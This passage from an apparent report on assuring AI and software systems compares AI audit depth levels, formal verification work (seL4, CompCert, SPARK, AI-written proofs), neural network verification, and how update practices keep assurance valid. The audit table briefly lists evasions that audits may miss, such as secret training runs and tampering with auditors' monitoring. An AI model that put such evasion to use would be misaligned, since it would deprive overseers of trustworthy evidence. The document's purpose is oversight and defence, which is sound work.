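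This is a good reply when the challengers are independent and well informed. A prosecutor can demand evidence, but an outside reviewer may see only what the developer chooses to share, and may want to be hired again. How much anyone can trust the result therefore depends on how deeply the outsiders could examine the system.

### From Common Criteria to AI Assurance Levels

Common Criteria has graded outside examination of IT products for decades. Its evaluators see more of the product at each level, and the developer has to describe it more rigorously:

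| Level | What the examination adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | Independent tests of the product's functions, with little help from the developer |
| 2 | A basic description of the design and the developer's own test results |
| 3 | More thorough testing and checks on how the developer protects its work |
| 4 | A more detailed design and a sample of the source code |
| 5 | A design in semi-formal notation, which is more precise than ordinary prose |
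| 6 | A mathematical model of the security policy and a more rigorous design |
| 7 | A mathematical specification and design, with proof that they correspond |

An AI auditor would have to adapt this scale. The auditor would learn little about a neural network from the source code that evaluators sample at level 4, and more from the weights, training data and test logs. A Common Criteria evaluation covers a defined product, whereas an AI company may run dozens of models and change them every week.

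*Frontier AI Auditing* applies its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to the company as a whole, because an auditor who assesses one model correctly can still misjudge the company. The public chatbot may be well controlled while staff use a riskier internal version. The company may have relaxed a filter since the test, or connected two safe components in an unsafe way. It may protect its public service well but leave the model weights poorly guarded. Higher levels are meant to rule out more of these misjudgments.

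| Level | Duration | Access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through its interface, and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that need sophisticated testing, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
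| AAL-2 | Several months or more | Some model internals, samples of logs, full safety cases and staff interviews | Negligence, selective reporting of test results and basic security failures | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment, including major secret training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditors' monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
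| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

An auditor can conclude more at higher levels. At AAL-1, the auditor might report that three weeks of tests found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they could also confirm that the company had run its own tests as described and followed its release procedure. At AAL-3, the auditor could confirm that no secret training run had exceeded an agreed size.

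The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. AAL-1 is a low minimum, since some other industries would not count such a limited engagement as an audit. But auditors can do it now, and it provides more evidence than a company's own assessment. In January 2026, the paper projected that AAL-2 would become practical by mid-2026. It said AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

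The cost estimates are also very uncertain. Automation could make audits cheaper, but auditors may need more computing power as the stakes rise. Even $1 million is probably a small expense for a leading AI company, while AAL-1 alone could cost more than the whole budget of a small defence project. Such a project would do better to rely on an existing audit of the model's developer and spend its own money examining how the project uses the model.

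Independence requirements also become stricter at higher levels. At AAL-1, auditors mainly have to disclose conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds waiting periods before people can move between the company and the auditor, and AAL-3 requires someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. When a company refuses access without a good reason, the paper recommends that auditors draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors can. Otherwise a company could protect its reputation by hiding its weakest system.

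### A rating that the weakest stage limits

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme for individual systems in ordinary organisations. An outside assessor interviews everyone from senior managers to the people the system affects, and collects data, code and test results. The assessor then marks 41 topics, from the system's purpose to its monitoring after release. Each topic gets one mark for how the team worked and another for the result, both from 1 ("lagging") to 4 ("industry-leading").

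These marks produce one of four ratings for each of five stages in the system's life:

| Rating | Meaning | When a stage gets it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assessor did not have enough access | The assessor could not mark at least one topic |
| 2 | The stage falls short of basic expectations | At least one mark is 1 |
| 3 | The stage meets basic expectations but not best practice | The lowest mark is 2 |
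| 4 | The stage meets best practice | Every mark is 3 or 4 |

The whole system then gets the rating of its weakest stage. If its data, modelling, testing and deployment all rate 4 but its purpose rates 2, the system rates 2. An average would give 3.6 and hide the low rating for purpose. The rule also stops a company from improving its rating by withholding records, because missing access at any stage reduces the overall rating to 1.

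The rule is harsh, however, because a single lagging mark out of 82 puts the system at 2, and poor documentation counts as much as having no plan for responding to harm. The scale also combines access with quality, so an excellent system with secret training data may get the same rating of 1 as a terrible system. A buyer should therefore read the ratings for each stage, not just the overall rating.

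Kim and colleagues tried the scheme on two real systems. One was meant to label business documents for a large private firm, which had abandoned it before putting it into use. The other, still under test, was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. The team interviewed four people about the document tool and seven about the housing tool.

The interviews revealed serious problems. Managers had pushed for the document tool partly to show that the business was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was technically feasible. The developers had also not consulted the tool's intended users enough at the start, and its designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". An end user of the housing tool wanted concrete information about how it would affect people but had no way to get it. Testing the model's accuracy would probably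 not have revealed any of these problems.

The team also interviewed six specialists in AI assurance, auditing or governance, who generally found the scheme comprehensive and expected that experienced assessors could use it. One thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI, and another could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance.

This is early evidence that the interviews can find problems, but the trials tested only the part of the scheme that examines how teams work. The researchers did not collect data, performance results or documentation from either system. They also used the first trial to develop the marking criteria. Nobody has shown that systems become safer after an assessment. The funders included a university centre that the accounting firm PwC sponsors. Accounting firms could gain from a market for AI assurance, which is another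 reason to want independent trials.

### When the audit is strong and the system is weak

Auditors could spend years inside a company with full access and conclude, with great confidence, that its safeguards are poor. The company could still truthfully advertise an AAL-3 audit, and a careless buyer might think the level means the safeguards are good.

Buyers can avoid this mistake by reading the findings as well as the level. *Frontier AI Auditing* mostly gives examples of favourable findings, because it expects companies to have a chance to fix problems before auditors publish. That chance gives companies a reason to improve, but if most published audits are favourable, buyers will confuse the level with the result even more easily.

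Kim and colleagues' scheme largely avoids this confusion, because a system needs both adequate access and good practice to rate 4. But their rating does not distinguish a three-week examination from a three-year one. A contract should therefore specify both the depth of the examination and the result the supplier must achieve. It might, for example, require an AAL-2 audit that covers the model the buyer will use, with no serious finding left unresolved.

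## Formal proof as the highest level, and what it costs

A buyer who pays for a deep audit still relies on the auditors' judgement, and another team might reach a different conclusion. A machine-checked proof needs less trust, because anyone can run the checker again and should get the same answer. This is one reason the National Academies call formal methods the gold standard for high-assurance software. *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems*, from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, goes further, claiming that nothing works better for hardening software and that nobody can hack software proven to do only what it should.

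The committee is more careful, saying that a proof covers only the behaviour people specified, under the conditions they chose to model. Within those limits it covers every case, which testing cannot do.

### What each technique rules out

The committee ranks commercial practices by the breadth and depth of the assurance they give. Formal proof comes first, then memory-safe programming languages, then the analysis tools that developers use on older code.

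Suppose a drone stores each incoming radio message in 512 bytes of memory, and an attacker sends a longer one. A careless program in the C language would copy the whole message anyway. The extra bytes would overwrite whatever lies next in memory, and a skilled attacker could use them to take control. The Internet Worm spread this way in 1988, through a program that set aside only 200 bytes for its input. Each technique deals with the fault differently:

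| Technique | What it does | What it excludes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A checker confirms a mathematical argument about every possible message | Any breach of the specification, if the assumptions hold | Mistakes in the specification, faulty hardware, and anything outside the model, such as timing |
| Memory-safe language | The compiler rejects an unsafe access, or a run-time check blocks it | Access to memory the program has no right to use | Wrong logic, and faults in code that bypasses the checks |
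| Static analysis | A tool examines the code without running it | Particular kinds of fault, if the tool considers every path | Faults it was not designed to find |
| Dynamic analysis | A tool runs the program on many messages | Only faults that those messages would trigger | Faults that need a message nobody tried |

Fuzzing is a form of dynamic analysis that feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs. If the drone's fault appears only when a four-byte field holds one particular value, a purely random message has about one chance in 4.3 billion of triggering it. Modern fuzzers improve those odds by using the message format. A crash during fuzzing shows a real fault, whereas static tools often report problems that can never occur.

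Memory-safe languages give strong assurance about one property, and good evidence shows that they work. Google's Chromium team reported in 2021 that memory errors caused more than 70% of its security vulnerabilities. On Android, the share fell from 76% to 24% over six years as developers wrote more new code in memory-safe languages such as Rust.

Rust still lets programmers mark sections as "unsafe" to bypass the compiler's checks. Lean (2026), the project behind the proof language of that name, attributes about two thirds of vulnerabilities in the Rust ecosystem to such code. However, reviewers can easily find the marked sections and concentrate on them. A Google team is building a tool that lets developers write formal specifications beside unsafe code and prove that it is sound. The checks also depend on the compiler being correct, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover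 previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic found a new bug in Rust's compiler.

Even a perfect memory check may only stop an attacker from taking over a program by making the program crash. That is a great improvement for a web browser, but a drone whose flight controller halts in mid-air may still hit someone.

For old code, techniques below formal proof are often the only practical ones, because organisations own far more C and C++ than they could rewrite. Proof also needs a statement of what the program should do, and the committee says formal methods are of little help once the developers no longer remember what they intended.

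### From stone to platinum

SPARK, a restricted version of the Ada programming language, lets a team move up gradually with one set of tools. AdaCore, which sells those tools, and the defence company Thales describe five levels of adoption:

| Level | What the tools establish | Where the guidance suggests using it |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | The code obeys SPARK's restrictions | As a step towards the higher levels |
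| Bronze | The program never reads a variable before setting it, and data flows only as declared | As much of the code as possible |
| Silver | No run-time errors, such as division by zero or writing outside an array | The default for critical software |
| Gold | Selected key properties, for example that landing gear never retracts on the ground | The parts responsible for those properties |
| Platinum | The code meets its full functional specification | The parts with the most critical requirements |

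At silver, the tool works out what must be true for each operation to be safe, then asks an automatic prover to confirm it. Suppose the drone's program copies *n* bytes only when *n* is at most 512, into positions numbered 0 to 511. The prover has to confirm, for all whole numbers *n* and *i*, that

(0 ≤ *i* < *n* and *n* ≤ 512) implies 0 ≤ *i* < 512.

That is true, so no message can overflow the memory. If the programmer had typed 513 by mistake, the condition would be false for *n* = 513 and *i* = 512, and the prover could not confirm it.

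A large program generates many of these conditions. The British air traffic system iFACTS, which predicts aircraft paths and warns of conflicts, has 250,000 lines of SPARK and may be the largest formally proven system. Its prover confirmed more than 150,000 conditions in about three hours. In the 1990s, an earlier version of the prover could take hours or days on a single subprogram.

The language made this easier by forbidding some convenient features. The iFACTS program could not allocate more memory while running, so its users had to decide in advance how many aircraft it might have to handle. That restriction suits air traffic control much better than it would a web browser.

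### How the seL4 proof works

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can access. Its developers published the original proof in 2009. The current proof connects three descriptions of the same system:

1. The **abstract model** defines in mathematical terms what the kernel may do. For example, it allows one program to write to another's memory only if it has permission.
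2. The **C code** is what the programmers wrote, with all the detail needed to do this quickly.
3. The **binary** is the set of instructions that the processor runs after a compiler has translated the C code.

At each step down, a proof shows that the lower description refines the one above it, meaning that it can do nothing the higher one does not allow. If *B*(*s*) is the set of all possible behaviours of a description *s*, then

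*B*(binary) ⊆ *B*(C code) ⊆ *B*(abstract model).

The team can then prove that the simple model has a property such as "no program writes to memory without permission". Since every behaviour of the binary is also a behaviour of the model, the binary has that property too. Proving confidentiality takes extra work, because it requires comparing runs to see whether a secret affected what an outsider could observe.

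The proof of the step from C to binary matters because a compiler can introduce errors, so a team that proved only its source code correct could still ship a faulty program. The proof does not cover the processor, which the team has to assume behaves as its manual describes.

At release, seL4 had about 10,000 lines of C and 200,000 lines of proof, or 20 lines of proof for each line of code. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines as the team covered more properties and processors. People wrote most of the proofs by hand.

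Gerwin Klein and colleagues, who led the original work, reported that the proof took about 20 person-years. About 9 of those went into general tools and methods, and about 11 into seL4 itself. Designing and writing the kernel took roughly 2. At 11 person-years per 10,000 lines, a program of a million lines would need 1,100 person-years, and probably more, because large programs tend to have more complicated connections between parts. The estimate is crude, but it explains why nobody has proved a whole desktop operating system this way.

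### Two tests of proved software

DARPA tested the approach in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, HACMS, by hiring people to break in. The programme started with a hobbyist quadcopter whose software was so interconnected that an attacker who entered one part could reach all the others. Researchers used formal methods to rewrite about 80,000 of the 100,000 lines of code, and they divided the mission computer into partitions. The hired attackers then failed to break in, as did later challengers at the hacking conference DEF CON.

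The next target was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a crew. Boeing's engineers believed it was immune to cyberattack, but the red team quickly broke into it and reached the flight-control computer. The researchers then applied the same methods as on the quadcopter, and the test continued in stages:

1. The red team had six weeks to break in and failed.
2. DARPA gave it control of a partition that ran the camera, as if an earlier attack had succeeded there. The red team could not get out of that partition or disrupt the rest of the helicopter.
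3. The red team tried again during a flight with two test pilots on board. It failed again, and the pilots noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.

The second stage is the most informative because it tested whether the barriers would hold after a break-in. A defender has to ask the same question about an AI agent under an attacker's control. The comparison with the original helicopter is also useful because it shows that the attackers were competent.

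But the researchers rewrote the software and separated its parts at the same time, so some of the improvement might have come from the partitions even without proofs, and the trial cannot show how much. The account is also DARPA's own, and the red team had only six weeks. DARPA writes that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their partition, but that is true only if the hardware and everything else outside the proof behaved as assumed.

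The other test, which included the C compiler CompCert, had a much better comparison. CompCert comes from the French research institute INRIA, and its developers proved that its main translation steps preserve the meaning of a program. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues published an experiment with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs with well-defined behaviour. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had a bug.

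This method found hundreds of bugs in mainstream compilers but only a handful in CompCert, all in the unproved front end, which reads the source text. The team spent about six processor-years looking for cases where the newest version of CompCert produced wrong code and found none. According to the committee, nobody had found a bug in the proved parts by 2025.

The testers ran the same programs through every compiler and did not need to know which parts of CompCert its developers had proved. They still found errors in CompCert only in the unproved parts. This is the best evidence in this field that proof prevents real faults, although a compiler is unusually well suited to proof, because the C standard already describes much of what it should do.

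### Who can afford it

Most of the committee's successful examples are small, all are critical and heavily used, and experts worked on them for a long time. Most of those experts had or were earning a doctorate in a related field. Automatic provers have improved greatly, but they can be fragile. Renaming a variable may cause a proof that previously worked to fail.

Proof has been worth the effort in some cases. Amazon Web Services used it to replace the engine that decides who may access customers' data, a decision the engine makes more than a billion times a second. Its engineers wanted to change the engine often, and ordinary reviews and tests would have taken too long to give enough confidence in each change. The new engine is also three times faster, because the engineers could prove that an optimised version still met the specification. A company with fewer customers would need to write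 the same proof but would gain far less from it.

DARPA estimates that about 80% of known software vulnerabilities involve parsers, the routines that read incoming data, and suggests that a limited budget would do most good there. A defence programme could prove the routine that reads radio messages correct and use cheaper methods for the rest. This seems a better use of ten specialists than spreading them across the whole system.

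The Pentagon lacks a reliable estimate of what formal proof costs. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes projects of about 24 months, jointly funded with each of the armed services, on systems in operational use. One of these systems is the MQ-9 Reaper, an armed Air Force drone. The projects will assess how much resilience formal-methods tools add and how much money, time and expertise they need. They also aim to speed up authorization to operate, the formal decision to accept a system's security risk and let it run.

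DARPA's related Accelerator funds smaller, 18-month projects in which tool developers work with defence contractors. A red team attacks the system, the developers apply their tools, and a second assessment measures the improvement and the effort it took. This design is sensible if the second red team gets as much time and information as the first. Lessons from both efforts will go into a guide for other programmes.

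DARPA had apparently published no measurements from either by December 2026. It reports that HACMS tools also worked on satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, but doesn't give the figures a programme manager would need to plan a budget.

### Can AI make proof routine?

Formal proof could become much cheaper if AI systems wrote the proofs. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published in October by Anthropic with the verification company Theorem, reports that Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries are part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that constantly runs fuzzers on widely used software.

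EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the property. For 239 places where fuzzers feed data into the libraries, the program will finish normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden bugs in software") explains the method:

1. Claude turned each existing fuzz test into a mathematical specification. A test that tries many inputs became a claim about all inputs within the limit.
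2. It wrote a proof about the compiled instructions, so nobody had to trust the compiler.
3. Rocq, an established proof checker, verified the proof.
4. Where the code had a bug, Claude repaired it and proved the new version.

The work exposed hundreds of bugs, including some that years of testing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory, so a fuzzer that quickly tries many small inputs would be unlikely to find it. Another could make a decompression routine write outside its permitted memory, and a third let users bypass a restriction on loading files.

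Claude's proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith (2026) in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. That is about 1.5 million lines per library, more than the entire seL4 proof had at its release. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the total at a billion lines. No person could read either amount, so confidence in the proofs depends on the checker and on the claims it checked.

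Anthropic acknowledges that these claims have limits. The proofs cover programs that do one thing at a time, on RISC-V processors, in a simplified model of the Linux operating system. Most servers and phones use other processors, and because the proofs concern compiled instructions, they do not automatically carry over to versions compiled for those processors. The property is also modest, since an image decoder that never crashed would satisfy it even if it turned every photograph upside down.

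Anthropic expects better models and reusable proofs to reduce the cost considerably, but it sells such models. A buyer would want to know the computing bill and staff time per library before comparing them with the 11 person-years for seL4. Because Rocq checks the proofs, outsiders need not trust Claude's reasoning, but somebody independent should still examine the specifications and the models of the processor and Linux.

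Outside commentators have so far welcomed the proofs but are wary of what people infer from them. Keles is very optimistic about the technique and says AI has made formal verification mainstream. But he still doesn't feel confident when he hears that a system has been "formally verified", because people mean so many different things by it. Three weeks before the study, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) made a related point in *The proof is in the spec*, about an Anthropic engineer who had used a model to formalise a product's code and fix a series of bugs. They welcomed the result but argued that such a run does not establish that the code is correct. They also argued that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. They work for a verification firm, which has an interest in that expertise remaining valuable.

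Anthropic's own later research supports them. Help Net Security reports an experiment on 21 known logic bugs, where a program breaks a rule it should follow. A model writing informal correctness proofs found 8 of the bugs from the source code alone, and all 21 when the researchers also gave it the rule. Fuzzing with the model's help found none without the rule and one with it. The model could reason about the code in both cases, and most of the difference came from telling it what the code should do.

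AI can write specifications too. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tested Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on a set of programming exercises. They judged 98.8% of its specifications arguably valid, but only 81.3% also passed the benchmark's test of equivalence to a reference answer. If people can disagree about what a short exercise requires, they will disagree much more about an air traffic system. Metz writes in *Cyber Defence* that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once real people use an application.

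The October study therefore extends proof beyond the most critical components, but mainly for properties that are the same in every program, such as not crashing, which can be required without consulting users. In SPARK's terms, silver may soon be practical for much ordinary software, but gold and platinum still need someone who knows what the particular system is for.

### What anyone can prove about a neural network

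For a learned component, the usual proof concerns a region of inputs. Let *f* be the network, *X* the region and *Y* the set of acceptable outputs. The verifier tries to show that

*f*(*x*) ∈ *Y* for every *x* in *X*.

One method carries bounds through the neural network layer by layer. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, 2*a* − *b*), where *a* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The verifier uses those bounds to compute the next layer's, and repeats this through the last layer. If even the worst final values are acceptable, the proof is complete.

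These bounds quickly become too loose. If two neurons both output *a*, their difference is always zero, but a verifier that tracks only their separate ranges computes a range of −0.2 to 0.2 for it. The verifier can then split the problem into smaller cases, for instance one where a neuron is active and one where it outputs zero. With 300 neurons, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. Good verifiers rule out most of them without checking each one, but they can still run out of time on difficult problems.

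Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that this can work on a useful network of that size. The networks they tested, designed for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, take a few numbers such as the distance and speed of another aircraft. For a defined range of situations in which the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the researchers proved that most of the networks would never issue an advisory that the way was clear. Engineers could specify that requirement because the inputs have a plain physical meaning.

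Verifiers have since handled much larger networks. Test problems in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for these tools, range from the ACAS Xu networks to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. The easiest VGG-16 problems allow changes to only one or a few pixels, so a proof about this large network may cover only a tiny set of inputs. Large language models have many billions of parameters, well beyond the networks in these benchmarks.

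Formal proof needs a precise specification, and better tools would not supply one. A verifier can prove that a pedestrian detector keeps its answer when any of 10,000 photographs is slightly brightened, but the proof does not cover new photographs. The requirement that matters is "detect every pedestrian", and without a definition of a pedestrian in pixels, there is no region *X* to give the verifier. Requirements for language are even harder to specify, because whether an answer is true or harmful depends on facts outside the text.

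Most verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that an attacker can exploit this difference to fool a network that a verifier has certified as robust. As with seL4's compiler, the proof has to cover the program that actually runs.

DARPA's CLARA programme tries to make more of an AI system provable by combining machine learning with automated reasoning, which works through explicit logical steps. A system for sorting casualties might use a network to recognise injuries in photographs and written rules to decide who gets treated first. A checker could confirm that the ranking followed the rules, but not that the network had recognised the injuries correctly. The approach is therefore most valuable where most of the risk is in the reasoning.

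*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes a more ambitious approach in which developers supply a world model that predicts the effects of an AI system's actions, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the system will meet the specification according to the model. The paper grades verifiers by the strength of their guarantees, from no quantitative guarantee, through tests and statistical estimates with increasingly firm error bounds, to formal proof. Even a formal proof provides little assurance if the world model is poor.

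Critics such as Andrew Dickson object that nobody can model the physical world, including people, accurately enough for such a proof to mean much. Supporters reply that the model can be made conservative by covering a wide range of winds, sensor errors and human actions, and that a run-time monitor can switch to a safe fallback when events no longer fit the model. This reply is reasonable for a cargo drone in a fenced corridor, where the physics is well understood and landing is usually safe. It is much less convincing for a chatbot that advises millions of people, because the model would have to predict what each of them might do with the advice.

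## Fielding early, and keeping a level valid through updates

A proof, test or audit covers only the version of a system examined, and AI developers may replace that version within months. Advocates of early fielding therefore argue against spending a year on assurance before release. They would release the system sooner and raise its assurance through updates.

### The case for speed

Pete Hegseth, Secretary of the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), took this position in a memo of 9 January, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). He called military AI a race in which "speed wins" and told officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment here means that an AI does not fully do what its users intend.

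Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying them. He ordered officials to eliminate "blockers" in areas such as authorization to operate, testing and certification. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not written into law. According to Annett and Giordano in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Emil Michael, who heads research and engineering at the department, has emphasised that it under-deployed AI in the past.

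The main argument is that delay costs lives or missions too. Suppose army engineers clear mines with equipment that misses 10 in every 1,000, and a new AI detector would miss only 6. If they sweep 1,000 mines a month, a six-month review leaves 24 mines in the ground that the detector would have found. Let *b* be the harm the system would prevent each month, *d* the months of delay, and *r* the harm that the extra assurance work would prevent. Fielding now is better when

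*b* × *d* > *r*.

Hegseth assumes that the left side is usually larger, but the memo contains no estimate of either side.

Models also go out of date quickly. If a supplier releases a new one every three months and approval takes nine, troops will always work with a model that is three releases old. David Raley, a Marine Corps programme manager quoted in GovCIO Media's *DOD Accelerates Software Modernization with Agile DevSecOps Push*, argued that the longer software takes to develop or authorize, the less secure it will probably be. He is surely right when the delayed update would fix a flaw that attackers already know about.

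Operators also find faults that testers miss. Suppose a fault appears once in 10,000 uses. A test campaign of 500 runs has about a 5% chance of triggering it, whereas 30,000 uses in the field have about a 95% chance. Hegseth plans to give commercial models to three million staff, who could reach 30,000 uses in a morning. But somebody still has to notice the fault, which is difficult if the wrong answer looks right.

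The National Academies' principle that any improvement in assurance is better than none also supports frequent updates. Their committee found that some commercial developers achieve relatively high levels of both agility and assurance compared with defence programmes, so faster releases need not mean weaker evidence. The principle applies best to a system already in service. If an update fixes half the known faults and adds no new ones, users should have it now. The principle gives much weaker support for fielding a new capability, because the alternative is whatever people use today, which may be slow but well understood.

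### What can void a level

An assurance level is a claim about one version of a system under stated operating conditions. For an AI assistant, the version includes the model's parameters, the prompt that instructs it, the tools it can use and the conventional code around it. If any of these changes, the old evidence may no longer apply, even if the system has improved.

| What changes | What comes into doubt | What the team must redo |
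|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains the model | Everything measured or proved about the old parameters | Checks on the new training data, performance and robustness tests, and any proof about the network |
| A supplier replaces the model without notice | The same, from an unknown date | Identify the new version, then repeat the performance, robustness and security tests |
| Someone edits the prompt | How well the model does its task and resists hidden instructions | Task tests and prompt-injection tests |
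| The model gets a new tool or permission | How much harm a wrong or hijacked output can do | Hazard analysis, permission checks, adversarial tests, and perhaps the choice of level |
| The data drift | Whether the old test data still resemble real use | Performance tests on recent, labelled data from the field |
| Attackers find a new method | Claims that the system withstands attack | Adversarial tests with the new method, and a review of the surrounding controls |

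The team can often keep some of its evidence after an update. If the network is retrained, for instance, a proof of the run-time monitor's code still holds, although engineers must check that the new network doesn't make errors more often than the design assumed. But if a new tool lets an email assistant pay invoices, the assistant's criticality rises, and its old level may be too low however well the model performs.

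A silent change by a supplier is the hardest to manage because the buyer may not know about it. The contract can require a fixed version and advance notice of changes. The buyer can also put the same 200 questions to the model every night. If it usually gets about 190 right and then gets 180, something has probably changed. The buyer should also compare individual answers, because a replacement model could get 190 right but get a different ten wrong.

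Drift can invalidate a level even when nobody has changed the system. Suppose a vehicle detector misses 2% of vehicles on bare ground and 12% in snow. In autumn, when snow appears in 5% of images, the detector misses 2.5% of vehicles overall. In winter, when snow appears in 60% of images, it misses 8%. A level based on the autumn figure no longer describes the detector's performance.

### Evidence from the build pipeline

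Software teams usually build new versions with an automated pipeline, which compiles the code, runs tests and prepares the release. The same pipeline can produce assurance evidence each time:

1. It records which code, models and outside components went into the version.
2. It scans the code for known weaknesses and runs the agreed tests, including performance tests for any learned component.
3. It blocks the release if a result falls below the required score.
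4. It signs the finished version, so that operators can detect tampering, and stores the results with it.

With an ordinary authorization to operate, a major update may have to wait for another security review. Under continuous authorization, an official approves the team's pipeline, monitoring and security practices, and the team can then release versions that pass the agreed checks. The official is in effect accepting versions that do not exist yet, so the checks have to be demanding.

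The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (Instruction 8430.01, 2026) has required this approach since 8 September. It applies to most of the department's software, apart from research and prototypes that have not moved into acquisition or use. Software on the department's networks must have machine-readable evidence of its components, security and build integrity. When an approved platform has produced that evidence, officials elsewhere in the department must accept it instead of repeating the assessment.

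An attacker who controlled the pipeline could approve their own malicious code, so the instruction requires the services and agencies to protect pipelines as critical infrastructure. It also requires periodic, independent government security tests, because automation provides only part of the evidence. DARPA's Capstone projects could add formal proofs to that evidence.

Continuous authorization mainly concerns security, so a targeting model could pass every security scan and still mistake a tractor for a missile launcher. The instruction also requires measurable performance benchmarks for each AI-enabled capability. The team must meet these before deployment and monitor them continuously afterwards. The instruction does not set the score at which a team must withdraw the system, so each programme has to choose its own.

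That choice is a trade-off between false alarms and slower detection. Suppose a detector normally misses 2% of vehicles and analysts check 500 known vehicles each week, so they should expect about ten misses. If the trigger is 11 misses, a detector working normally will set it off in about two weeks out of five, and people will soon ignore it. If the trigger is 20, the same detector will set it off only about once in six years. If the true miss rate rises to 5%, the higher trigger would still catch the problem in the first week about 87% of the time.

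Before fielding, the programme should set the trigger, decide who must act on it, and decide what will replace the system. Commanders who have come to depend on a tool will have strong reasons to explain away a week of poor performance.

### Code that AI wrote

AI coding tools make frequent updates easier, but they also produce more code for people to check. The Department of War's instruction treats AI-generated code as "unverified input", and teams must review and test it about as rigorously as code written by hand. Developers remain accountable for it. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change that affects a security-critical or safety-critical function.

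Human approval is a sensible requirement, but it may be a weak check. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on each change can approve 24 in an eight-hour day. If AI tools produce 200 changes a day, the team needs eight or nine reviewers, or its reviewers will approve code they have barely read. The instruction does not limit how much one person may approve, so a programme that relies on human approval as evidence should measure how long reviewers spend on each change and how often they reject one.

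Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. If researchers later discover that one version of a coding model often mishandles encryption keys, a team with these records can find the affected code quickly, without searching everything. The department allows only authorized AI tools whose developers met the cybersecurity requirements in its AI tailoring guide.

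The instruction is more careful than Hegseth's memo might suggest. It aims for speed by automating evidence and sharing it between programmes, but keeps human approval and independent tests. But agencies can ask for exceptions, and the Barrier Removal Board can waive non-statutory requirements. The level of assurance that programmes get in practice will depend on how often officials grant such requests.

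### Approving changes in advance

The US medical device regulator handles updates more precisely. A manufacturer must generally resubmit a device for review if a change affects its intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This is a problem for AI software, which manufacturers may want to retrain several times a year. Under a predetermined change control plan, the regulator reviews planned changes along with the original device, and the manufacturer can then make them without a new submission.

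The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts of such a plan. For invented software that finds collapsed lungs on X-rays, they might look like this:

- **Description of modifications:** the company will retrain the model on images from more hospitals and extend it to two new types of X-ray machine. It will not add other diseases.
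- **Modification protocol:** the company will test each new version on images from hospitals that supplied no training data. The version must find at least 95% of collapsed lungs, and must do no worse than the current version for any age group.
- **Impact assessment:** retraining should reduce missed cases, but could improve results for young adults while making them worse for the elderly. The separate tests for each age group address that risk.

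The regulator authorizes the plan only if it finds the device acceptable with every modification in the plan. Suppose the company then retrains the model, and the new version finds 97% of collapsed lungs and does no worse for any age group. The company can release it and should update the label if the change affects how people use the device. If the new version finds only 93%, the company keeps the old one in use. The company can also skip a planned change without breaching the plan.

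Releasing the 93% version anyway would deviate from the plan. The FDA warns that a significant change outside the plan probably needs a new submission, and that a deviation would generally make the device legally "adulterated and misbranded". The agency could then seek a court order or seize the product. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer with an authorized plan must follow that plan.

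US manufacturers can often get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an earlier one. If the earlier device has a change plan, they must compare the new device with the version that existed before any changes under that plan. This rule helps prevent a gradual decline in which each product is slightly worse than an already altered predecessor. Once the changed version has been cleared through a later submission, other manufacturers can use it for comparison.

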